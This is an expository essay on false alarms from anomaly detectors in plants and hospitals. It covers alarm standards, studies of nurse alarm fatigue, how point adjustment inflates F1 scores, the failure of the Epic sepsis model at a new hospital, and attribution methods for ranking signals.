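A new detector adds its alarms to those from existing systems. The equipment users' association EEMUA publishes a guide to plant alarms, Publication 191, now in its fourth edition (*Alarm Systems*, 2024). According to ABB's summary of the guide, an operator should get fewer than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682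 all give 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics* defines an "alarm flood" as a rate the operator can't manage, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

These targets come largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees, not from experiments, and many plants miss them. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) examined 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third met the target of less than one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter had one to two in that time. According to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, thousands of alarms a day are common in chemical plants.

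The targets also limit only the total number of alarms, true or false. One alarm per ten minutes is 144 a day, so the plant detector's 14 false alarms a day would use about a tenth of the allowance. An owner could install it and still meet the standard, although almost none of its alarms would be real. Axelsson, whom Beznosov (2012) quotes in his lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, recommended instead comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect.

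Hospitals have better data on whether alarms are true. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the recorded heart traces and other signals, and judged 88.8% of them false.

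A single patient, whose heart gave a weak electrical signal in most of the leads, produced 45% of the checked alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the alarms from other patients must have been false too. The share of alarms that were false ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% for a slow ventricular rhythm.

Some of the excess alarms came from the monitors' settings rather than their algorithms. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat triggered an average of 211 alarms an hour over six days, partly because the patient's heart rate stayed around the hospital's standard upper limit of 130 and nobody raised the limit.

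Newer measurements still show a heavy alarm load. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports averages of 123 to 157 alarms per bed per day in four units, with the higher figures in the two COVID-19 units. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports up to 152 alarms per patient per day for children outside intensive care. Hospitals count alarms in different ways, so these figures cannot show whether the load has risen or fallen since 2013. They also come mostly from conventional monitors, and learned detectors might do better or worse.

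### What people do with alarms they expect to be false

In laboratory experiments, people respond less to alarms that are less often true. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) gave participants a demanding tracking task and interrupted it with warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both good tracking and fast responses. Participants responded quickly when most warnings were true and mostly slowly when few were. When the proportion of true warnings was in between, their responses split between fast and slow. Getty and colleagues concluded that these strategies were close to optimal for the payoffs.

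Ignoring an alarm can therefore be sensible. Suppose a check costs $100 of an operator's time, and a real event that nobody checks causes $100,000 of avoidable damage. Checking saves money only if more than one alarm in 1,000 is true. For the plant detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, only one alarm in 5,257 is true, so checking costs more than it saves. Checking is well worth it for the version with one false alarm a week, because one alarm in 53 is true. On these figures, an operator would be right to ignore the first detector, and better training would not change that.

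People do not always choose well which alarms to answer. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. Someone who responds to a random three-quarters of alarms when three-quarters are true will miss a quarter of the real events. If nothing distinguishes the alarms from one another and one is worth answering, then all of them are worth answering.

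Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on the ward.

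Many of the other alarms were correct but unimportant. On the ward, 87% of the heart-rate alarms were correct, but none required action. A developer who counted correct readings would therefore report 87% precision, while a nurse who counted alarms that required action would report zero.

For potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, Bonafide and colleagues found a median response time of 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had set off more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness, and the researchers filmed only in the daytime on weekdays. Four nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras.

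In the team's larger follow-up, the average response took over ten minutes and under 1% of alarms were actionable, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) adds that response time depended on how long the nurse had been working, how tired the nurse was, how ill the patient was, and how many patients each nurse had.

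Little comparable evidence exists about operators of learned detectors. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff tolerate false alarms, so he relied on research from power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He concluded that most operators would have stopped trusting a detector by the time half its alarms were false. He also repeated the old advice that burglars should break in during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

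### Is "alarm fatigue" the right name?

Drew and colleagues use "alarm fatigue" to mean that clinicians become desensitised by large numbers of false or irrelevant alarms. The term became prominent after a patient died in 2010. Several low-heart-rate alarms went off before the patient's cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. US government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

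Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015), in *Alarm system management*, object that programmes to reduce alarm fatigue don't show hospitals how to stop clinicians from ignoring critical alarms. In the literature they reviewed, the total number of alarms had no demonstrated direct effect on response. Studies most often linked response to informativeness, which Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce define as the share of alarms that convey a specific event and how dangerous it is. Informativeness ranged from 1% to 20% across healthcare. It is a stricter measure than precision because it excludes true alarms that don't show the nurse what is wrong.

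The objection changes the remedy. Silencing half the alarms at random should help somewhat if nurses are worn out by noise, but if they have learned that alarms are rarely true, it leaves precision unchanged and also removes half the real warnings.

The experiments by Getty and colleagues support Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce, but the ward results are harder to reconcile with their view. About 99% of the ward alarms were non-actionable, so informativeness could vary little, yet nurses still responded more slowly as the number of alarms rose. The number of alarms may itself matter, or the nurses may have been busier, or they may have known that a particular child's sensor kept slipping. Until someone separates these explanations, a hospital should measure both the number of alarms and the share worth answering.

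### Setting an alarm budget

An alarm budget is the number of false alarms per day or week that staff can handle, and the plant owner or hospital should set it before anyone tests the detector. If an operator can spare one hour a week for false alarms and each takes 20 minutes to investigate, the budget is three a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so a detector that decides every minute can have a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.03% if each false alarm lasts one minute. If false alarms last 20 minutes on average, a rate of 0.6% produces the same three alarms. A display that cut the investigation to two minutes would let the operator handle 30 false alarms in the same hour, as long as the operator could dismiss them correctly.

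The developer meets the budget by raising the threshold, which makes the detector miss more real events. Figures from Gim and colleagues show this effect. They counted an alarm, true or false, for each eight-hour period in which a patient's score reached the threshold. The middle column gives their rates converted to a hospital unit with 20 occupied beds.

| Threshold on a 0–100 scale | Alarms a day | Pre-arrest moments caught |
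|---|---|---|
| 66 | 6.7 | 80% |
| 99 | 1.4 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 42% |

Cutting alarms from about seven a day to one eliminates nearly half the detections. The share of patients detected probably falls less, since the model may miss a patient at one moment and catch them at another. Gim and colleagues let each unit choose its own threshold, which seems right because units differ in staffing and in how often their patients have arrests. Comparing detectors at the same number of alarms per day is also fairer, since a developer can't gain sensitivity by allowing more false alarms.

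Staff can also reduce false alarms by waiting to see whether an alarm persists. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. If errors were independent, requiring alarms in two consecutive minutes would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to 0.01%, which would meet the plant's target of one a week. But if false alarms come in runs of 20 minutes, a false alarm in one minute is nearly always followed by another in the next, and the rule removes only about 5% of episodes. Waiting works better where most alarms are brief. In the Kenyan unit, a 30-second delay would have removed 87% of alarms, but it would also have delayed the response to a baby whose oxygen really was falling.

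Another way to raise precision is to detect more kinds of event. If a plant detector raises one false alarm a week and catches one attack a year, about 2% of its alarms are real. If it also caught 50 equipment faults a year, about half would be real. The operator would have more reason to answer the alarms, but would have to work out each time whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

A hospital can measure how many more deteriorating patients its detector misses under a tighter limit on false alarms, because patients deteriorate every week and the records show which ones it missed. A plant with one attack a year can't measure this from its own history. If its owner lowers the limit from three false alarms a week to one, the operators will notice fewer false alarms within a month, but it may take years to find out which attacks the detector now misses.

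## Why do good test scores fail to carry over to a real plant or ward?

Because a single plant sees so few attacks, developers test industrial detectors on recordings made elsewhere, usually with attacks staged by researchers. Hospitals have plenty of real events, but a vendor often develops and tests its model on data from other hospitals' patients. In both fields, a detector can do well on the test and badly in use. The gap comes partly from the data and partly from how developers calculate the score.

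### The water test sets

The SWaT recording covers 11 days: seven of normal operation and four containing 36 attacks. A sister testbed, Water Distribution (WADI), sends water through a network of tanks to simulated consumers. Its recording covers 16 days, with 15 attacks in the last two, and has more than 120 signals. Most papers on learned detectors for plants use at least one of these two recordings.

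SWaT and WADI are water systems with real pumps, which makes them better than most alternatives, but attacks take up about 12% of the SWaT test period and 6% of WADI's. A plant with one 20-minute attack a year is under attack for 0.004% of the time. Precision measured on SWaT therefore does not predict precision at such a plant, as the previous section explains. A week of normal operation also contains few of the things that cause false alarms in practice, such as a change of season or a replaced sensor.

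The labels also distort test scores. They mark when an attack ran, but a tank drained in an attack takes time to refill. An alarm during the recovery counts as false even though the plant is still in an abnormal state. Kim and colleagues (2022) also question some of SWaT's labels in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*.

Many developers report the best score that any threshold would have given on the test data, but a plant owner has to choose the threshold before an attack happens.

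### How one hit becomes a high score

Papers in this field usually report F1, a single number that combines precision and sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. Developers often calculate it after a step called point adjustment. If the detector flags any reading during a real event, point adjustment counts every reading in that event as flagged. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the rationale that, after one correct alarm, an operator can look at the data and find the rest of the anomaly.

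Suppose a recording has ten readings and an attack covers readings 4 to 8. The detector flags reading 2, which is a false alarm, and reading 6.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |
| Flagged | | ● | | | | ● | | | | |
| After adjustment | | ● | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | |

Before adjustment, one of the detector's two flags is correct, so precision is 0.50. It catches one of five attack readings, so sensitivity is 0.20. Together these give an F1 of 0.29. After adjustment, five of six flags are correct and sensitivity is 1.00, so F1 rises to 0.91. A worked example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) shows a similar jump in F1, from 0.32 to 0.85.

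Giving full credit for catching the attack is reasonable, since one alarm may be all the operator needs. But the adjustment inflates precision, here to 83%, even though one of the operator's two alarms was false. The distortion grows with the length of the attack. At one reading a second, one lucky flag in a 20-minute SWaT attack counts as 1,200 correct flags, while each false alarm still counts once.

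A detector that flags readings at random can score well with point adjustment. If it flags 1% of readings, its chance of missing all 1,200 readings of a 20-minute attack is about 1 in 170,000. Attacks take up 12% of the recording, so its adjusted precision is 93% and its F1 is about 0.965. It would also flag 864 normal seconds a day. This estimate assumes that all attacks last 20 minutes, but it is close to what Kim and colleagues measured. With point adjustment, their random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, rivaling the best published detectors. Without it, the same scores got 0.216 and 0.109, the same as flagging every reading.

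Kim and colleagues also tested an untrained neural network, which performed about as well as existing methods even without point adjustment. An untrained network predicts values close to zero for every signal, so its error mostly reflects how far each reading is from the signal's average. On these test sets, many trained models apparently did little better than this crude measure.

Researchers have since proposed other scoring rules. One gives credit only if the detector flags a set percentage of the event, and another only if it flags one of the event's first few readings. *Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends a composite F-score for cases in which one warning is enough. This score counts false alarms reading by reading and detections event by event. In the ten-reading example, precision stays at 0.50, sensitivity is 1.00 and the composite F-score is 0.67.

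*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors can score well under the replacement scoring rules, using six collections of test data that did not include SWaT or WADI. A single random run rarely scored close to a real detector, but keeping the best of many runs changed the result. Under affiliation-F1, a popular rule, the best of 41 runs reached at least 90% of the top real detector's score on 98% of the series. Rules based on precision and sensitivity were much less vulnerable. A developer who trains a network from many random starting points and publishes the best result is doing something similar, perhaps without meaning to, so a score is hard to judge unless the developer reports the number of attempts.

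Scores in older papers are hard to compare because some use point adjustment and others do not. According to *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2026), it remains unclear which methods perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

### From a simulator to a pilot plant

Chemical engineers often test detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant published in 1993. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors on this simulator and on a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich. The team ran the plant with water, a mixture of butanol and water, and a reactive mixture of ethers. All the faults were physical, such as clogging, overheating and operating errors, and some were induced by the team. They scored the detectors by how well the flagged periods overlapped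 with the actual fault periods, without point adjustment.

The average F1 fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 on the plant, and no detector exceeded 0.718 on any of the three materials. Hartung and colleagues name three causes. Faults in the simulator begin as sudden steps and last for the whole run, while real faults develop slowly. Sensor noise is 5 to 20 times higher in the plant than in the simulator. The plant's controllers compensate for faults, which makes them harder to detect. If a column starts to cool, for example, the controller adds heat to keep the temperature normal, so the fault shows up only in the heating power.

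Hartung and colleagues also point out that anomalies in the simulator are easy to detect. Another group's untrained neural network reached an F1 above 0.93 on the simulator's data, higher than any of the 30 detectors Hartung and colleagues compared, although the two groups may have scored their detectors differently.

Even the plant scores may overstate how well the detectors work. Anomalies made up 25% to 41% of the plant's test readings, depending on the material. A detector that flagged every reading would get an F1 of 0.40 for water, 0.58 for butanol and 0.53 for the ethers if scored reading by reading. The 30 detectors averaged 0.43, 0.54 and 0.63. The overlap scoring makes this comparison rough, but the averages do not look much better than flagging everything.

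One pilot plant cannot represent the whole industry, and Hartung and colleagues removed startups and shutdowns from the data. *NoBOOM* (2025), a related collection of test data, adds labelled recordings from a running process at the chemical company BASF, so later comparisons don't have to depend on one university's equipment.

### The same attacks on a simulator and a sodium plant

Hartung and colleagues could not keep the faults constant, because each process had its own. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), a preprint from Argonne National Laboratory, addresses this by adding the same artificial attacks to two sets of recordings. One set comes from the Tennessee Eastman simulator and has 53 signals, and the other comes from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium and has 143. The nine attacks include slowly drifting sensors, small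 setpoint changes that look like an operator's work, and replaying old readings over live ones. Two of the attacks could not run on the simulator because it lacks the necessary equipment.

Each attack has four levels of severity, which depend on how each signal normally behaves. Most results use the second level. At that level, readings can go beyond anything previously recorded but stay within limits that Blakely set for each signal, mainly from its past readings, so a limit alarm set at those limits would not go off.

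Blakely also limited false alarms to 0.1% of normal readings before seeing any results. At one reading every 30 seconds, a detector checks 2,880 readings a day, so the limit allows about three false alarms a day.

The 11 detectors included four classical statistical methods and two neural networks. The table shows the share of attacked readings that the best method of each kind flagged within the budget.

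| Attack | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Imitating an operator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Moving linked signals together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Replaying old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
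| Drifting sensor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Blakely concludes that detection rates do not carry over from the simulator to the plant, but the table shows this mainly for the neural networks. The best of the four classical methods for each attack lost its perfect score only on the oscillating flow, where the score fell almost to zero. Picking the best method separately for each attack makes the classical group look better than it would in practice, because an owner would have to run all four and accept their combined false alarms.

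An operator might still notice an attack that has a low detection rate in the table. Most of the attacks last an hour, or 120 readings, so a rate of 0.10 means about 12 flagged readings, and one might be enough to bring an operator to the screen. In such cases, scoring every reading separately understates how well a detector works, while point adjustment overstates it. But no detector caught the replayed readings, which had been normal when the plant first produced them.

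Detectors' rankings carried over better than their detection rates. With all severity levels pooled, detectors that did well on the simulator tended to do well on the plant, although about 22% of detector pairs swapped places at the 0.1% budget. Blakely does not claim statistical significance, because the evidence is weaker when only the second severity level is counted. Rankings were more stable when the process changed than when the attack changed. This may explain why Hartung and colleagues found less stable rankings, since both the process and the faults changed in their comparison. A neural network called LSTM-2S2-P ranked 28th of 30 on their simulator but had the best average F1 on their plant.

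An owner might therefore learn more from a test with the right kind of attack at another plant than from a test with the wrong kind at their own. But that is a lot to infer from only two processes, a simulated chemical plant and a real sodium facility. The two also differ in other ways, so Blakely's design cannot separate the effect of simulation from the effect of those differences.

The study has other limits. Blakely set the thresholds using the detectors' training data, which can make false-alarm rates look lower than they would be on new data. He added the attacks to existing recordings, so the plant's controllers could not respond to them. None of the attacks adapted to the detector, as a skilled attacker's might. The plant ran steadily in 96% of the recorded segments, and Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products.

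### Moving a detector to another plant

Plant owners could buy detectors much more easily if developers could adapt one built for a water works to a power station with little extra effort. Wolsing (2026) reviewed the field in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* and found that researchers seldom try to adapt detectors this way. They work in separate groups for each industry, and many detectors read only one communication protocol, the format in which a plant's devices exchange messages.

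Wolsing's dissertation proposes a common data format so that a detector can run on recordings from different plants without a rewrite, and it concludes that detectors can adapt to different industries. This is compatible with Blakely's finding that a detector's score at one plant is a poor guide to its score at another, because the format only makes it practical to train and test an existing method at a new plant. Retraining alone was not enough for Blakely's detectors, which did badly at the sodium facility even after training on normal data from it.

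### A sepsis model in a new hospital

The best-known failure of this kind in medicine involved the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-records company Epic supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs such as vital signs and laboratory results. A statistician could have followed it easily, but it was a black box to most doctors because Epic had published little about it.

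In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes. For each stay, they compared the highest score, excluding any from after sepsis had begun, with whether the patient developed sepsis. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis.

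Epic's sepsis model scored a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen stay without it 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and flagged 18% of all stays. Of the flagged stays, 12% involved sepsis, which was less than twice the rate across all stays.

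The staff already knew about many of the cases the model caught. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

A model's test result also depends on when its scores are taken. Wong and colleagues found that the 63% rose to 80%, within the range Epic had reported, if they included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began. By then the patient is visibly ill and doctors have often ordered tests, so a high score is easier to produce and less useful.

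Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning that a hospital needs to do before using the model. Local tuning does matter, and a different threshold would have changed the sensitivity and the number of alerts. But the 63% does not depend on any threshold, so only a change to the model could have improved it. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic was revising the model. The company changed the inputs and the definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it.

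Another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues (2024), examined timing again in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, before the revision. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time with scores from the whole stay. This fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before the first order for a blood culture, a common test when doctors suspect infection. The model's scores apparently reflected doctors' suspicion as well as the patient's illness.

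These results are for the old version. If hospitals follow Epic's advice to train the new one locally, each will have a somewhat different model, so hospitals will learn less from one another's evaluations.

Some clinical models stay accurate in a new hospital. The cardiac-arrest model that Gim and colleagues tested still did well at ranking moments by risk at a second hospital. Its task was easier in one respect, because a cardiac arrest has a clear time, while hospitals and researchers define the start of sepsis differently. A model can look worse in a new hospital just because that hospital counts different patients as cases.

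### Attack traffic from a laboratory

Detectors that monitor the network traffic of medical devices get some of the highest test scores. A common test set is CICIoMT2024, which Dadkhah and colleagues (2024) recorded in a laboratory at the University of New Brunswick. It covers 40 devices, 15 of them simulated, and 18 kinds of attack. Papers based on this test set commonly report accuracy above 99% at separating attacks from normal traffic.

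About 97% of the records are attack traffic, so a detector that calls everything an attack is already 97% accurate. A detector with 99.5% accuracy could still raise a false alarm on about one normal record in six, if all its errors fell on the 3% of records that are normal. Its actual false-alarm rate may be much lower, but readers can't tell that from accuracy alone. In a hospital nearly all traffic is normal, so staff would want to know the false-alarm rate first.

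Most of the attack records also come from floods, in which an attacker sends huge numbers of messages to overwhelm a device. Floods look very different from normal traffic. The hidden connection in the Contec monitor is harder to detect because the device contacts one extra address and otherwise behaves as usual, so a detector with near-perfect scores on floods may still miss it. Developers also usually train and test on traffic from the same laboratory, so the detector may have partly learned that laboratory's network, which no hospital shares.

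### Do complex models beat simple ones?

If a simple model detects as much as a complex one, an owner can choose the one staff understand without losing detection. In industry, the usual simple alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which engineers have used to monitor plants since the early 1990s. PCA finds the main patterns in how signals rise and fall together during normal operation, such as the level in a water tank rising when inflow exceeds outflow. It then rebuilds each new set of readings from those patterns alone. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the actual and rebuilt readings, which increases when the readings break a pattern. PCA is also a learned detector, but an engineer can inspect the patterns it uses.

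Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, consistently beats simple methods on real data. The best deep method for each material gave an average F1 of 0.624, compared with 0.562 for the best simple method. But the deep figure combines two detectors, LSTM-2S2-P for water and butanol and another network for the ethers, while the simple figure comes from one detector throughout. An owner who had to choose one deep detector for all three materials would get 0.590 at best, according to the detailed results published with the paper. Only seven of the 26 deep methods beat the best simple one. PCA, another simple method, scored 0.545; 13 deep methods scored higher and 12 scored lower.

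As a group, the simple methods also ranked first on a second measure, which averages precision over all thresholds. Deep learning therefore had a small advantage for someone who already knew which network to choose. That is hard to know in advance, since LSTM-2S2-P had ranked near the bottom on the simulator.

Blakely's results favour the classical methods much more strongly. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Hartung and colleagues gave each method up to 24 hours to find good settings, while Blakely never adjusted the neural networks' initial settings. The low alarm budget could matter too. Blakely also cites Kravchik and Shabtai, who found that PCA detected attacks well on three public industrial test sets after the data were suitably prepared.

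Simple methods still miss some attacks. One of Blakely's classical detectors looks for sudden changes in the readings. When an attack froze a sensor at a false value, this detector scored it as less anomalous than a healthy sensor, because the frozen readings had no noise. PCA caught the same attack perfectly. An owner who runs two simple detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things.

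Rules about single signals are even simpler, for example that a reading must stay within its past range or must not stay unchanged for too long. Wolsing argues that researchers have favoured complex methods with little justification, and reports that these minimal detectors perform about as well as complex ones. Blakely's plain limit alarm did much worse. It gave no false alarms, but for most attacks it caught nothing below the most severe level, where it caught only about a tenth of the readings.

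Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. Blakely designed most of his to stay within each signal's limits, so a limit alarm cannot detect them. Many of the attacks in public test sets such as SWaT push a signal to an unusual value, which would also explain why an untrained network did so well there. Simple rules are enough to catch a careless attacker, but an attacker who knows the plant's limits can avoid them.

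In hospitals, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a strong, simple alternative to black-box detectors. Like the Modified Early Warning Score in the Dutch patch trial, it is a sum of points that a nurse can work out on paper. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six scores on about 363,000 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. They measured how often each score ranked patients correctly by whether they would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

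| Score | Type | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | Learned | 89.5% |
| NEWS2, the current version of NEWS | Points | 83.1% |
| NEWS | Points | 82.9% |
| Rothman Index | Commercial, classed as AI | 82.8% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Learned | 80.8% |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points | 75.7% |

The best learned score, eCART, clearly beat NEWS, but Epic's did worse than NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand. Edelson has a stake in the company that sells eCART, so an independent comparison would be useful. eCART also uses laboratory results and trends over time, which NEWS leaves out, so part of its lead may come from this extra information rather than its complexity. Comparing eCART with a points score that uses the same inputs would show how much, and hospital staff could still follow every step of the points score.

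## What can an explanation tell the person who must act?

An early warning score shows a nurse which vital signs added points. A neural network's alarm shows an operator only that the total error is too high, so developers often add attribution, which ranks signals by how much they contributed to the alarm. The ranking can direct the operator to the right tank, but it can't show whether a sensor there has failed, an attacker has changed its reading, or the alarm is false.

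### Three ways to rank the signals

The simplest method ranks signals by raw error, the squared difference between the predicted and observed values. In the first section's example of a false water level, the level sensor accounts for 1.44 of the total error of 1.46, so it ranks first. The detector has already calculated these errors, so they only need to be sorted.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are signals and the winnings are the anomaly score. The software gives some signals their current readings and the rest typical values, then measures how much the score rises when one more signal gets its current reading. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control System Cybersecurity*, give the formula for signal $k$:

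$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

$N$ is the set of all signals, $S$ is a group of signals that excludes $k$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the signals in $S$ have their current readings. The fraction makes the result an average over every order in which the software could add the signals. Two signals have only two possible orders, so for a level sensor $L$ and an outflow sensor $F$ the formula becomes:

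$$\phi_L=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{L\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{L,F\})-v(\{F\})\bigr]$$

The table gives invented scores for two attacks. In one, the false level reading jumps. In the other, the attacker freezes the level reading at an ordinary value while the pump keeps running, so each reading looks normal by itself.

| Signals at their current readings | Score, level jumps | Score, level frozen |
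|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Level only | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Outflow only | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the level jumps, its Shapley value is half of 0.38 plus half of 0.48, or 0.43, and the outflow gets 0.05. When the level is frozen, each signal gets 0.24. The even split is reasonable because the alarm comes from the mismatch between the two signals. But the attacker falsified only one of them, and the operator can't tell from the Shapley values which one.

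SWaT's 51 signals form more than two quadrillion possible groups, so the software estimates Shapley values from a sample of them. A developer can compute these estimates without seeing inside the model, by running it many times on altered inputs.

Gradient methods need the model's parameters. They measure how steeply the score would change if one reading changed slightly. The version that Fung and colleagues call a saliency map multiplies this slope by the reading itself:

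$$a_j = x_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}$$

If the level is 0.5 standard deviations above its average and the slope is 0.8, the level's attribution is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. When readings are measured from their averages, a sensor frozen at exactly its average gets an attribution of zero, however steep the slope.

Developers hope such rankings will help operators. An engineer at the University of Warwick told Communications of the ACM that explainable AI can help grid operators make control-room decisions, and Do and colleagues expect it to promote operators' trust. They ranked the signals behind one alarm in data from a gas pipeline, and the top three were two controller settings and a valve. They suggest that engineers check those parts first and, if all the equipment works, conclude that the cause is a cyberattack. This procedure doesn't allow for false alarms. About 15% of the samples their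 detector flagged were normal, in a test where a fifth of all samples were anomalies. Anomalies would be much rarer in a working pipeline, so a larger share of the flagged samples would probably be normal.

### How often does the ranking find the manipulated signal?

Earlier studies suggested that raw error works well, but they tested few attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai reported success on eight of ten, and Hwang and Lee tested two. Fung and colleagues used 156 manipulations of single signals: 67 from the staged attacks on SWaT and WADI, and 89 that they created on the Tennessee Eastman simulator. The five detectors they tested were three neural networks with different designs and two statistical methods that model each signal separately.

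Fung and colleagues compared eight attribution methods with raw error, starting with an artificial test in which one altered input caused all the error. For one of the SWaT networks, raw error ranked the altered signal about 16th on average, while saliency maps and Shapley values ranked it between second and third. They then tried the three best methods on the manipulations, using the data available when the alarm sounded, and raw error did better than all three.

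The table shows how often raw error ranked the manipulated signal first or among the top ten, counting only manipulations that the detector caught.

| Detector | Ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of past readings | 8% | 35% |
| Departure from each signal's usual pattern | 18% | 47% |
| Neural network, CNN | 39% | 68% |
| Neural network, GRU | 30% | 72% |
| Neural network, LSTM | 24% | 66% |

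Even the best detector ranked the right signal first in slightly under 39% of cases. The weighted sum did worst, although any engineer can read its weights. Fung and colleagues think it did worst because the statistical methods cannot account for relationships between signals. When an attacker changes one signal and the rest of the plant responds, these methods are likely to flag the responding signals too.

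A ranking can still be useful when its first entry is usually wrong. With the CNN, ranking signals by raw error put the manipulated signal 19% of the way down the list on average, which would be about tenth in a plant with 51 signals. An operator checking signals in random order would need 26 checks on average. At two minutes per check, the ranking would cut the search from 52 minutes to about 20. This calculation applies only to real attacks, because after a false alarm the screen still shows a ranked list but there is no manipulated signal to find.

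Timing explains much of the disappointing performance. If the alarm sounds 10 seconds into an attack, most of the 50 readings that the neural networks use are from before the attack. If it sounds several minutes in, other parts of the plant have reacted and also show large errors. Rankings were usually best for alarms between 50 and 100 seconds after the attack began, but only 10 of the CNN's 103 detections fell in that period.

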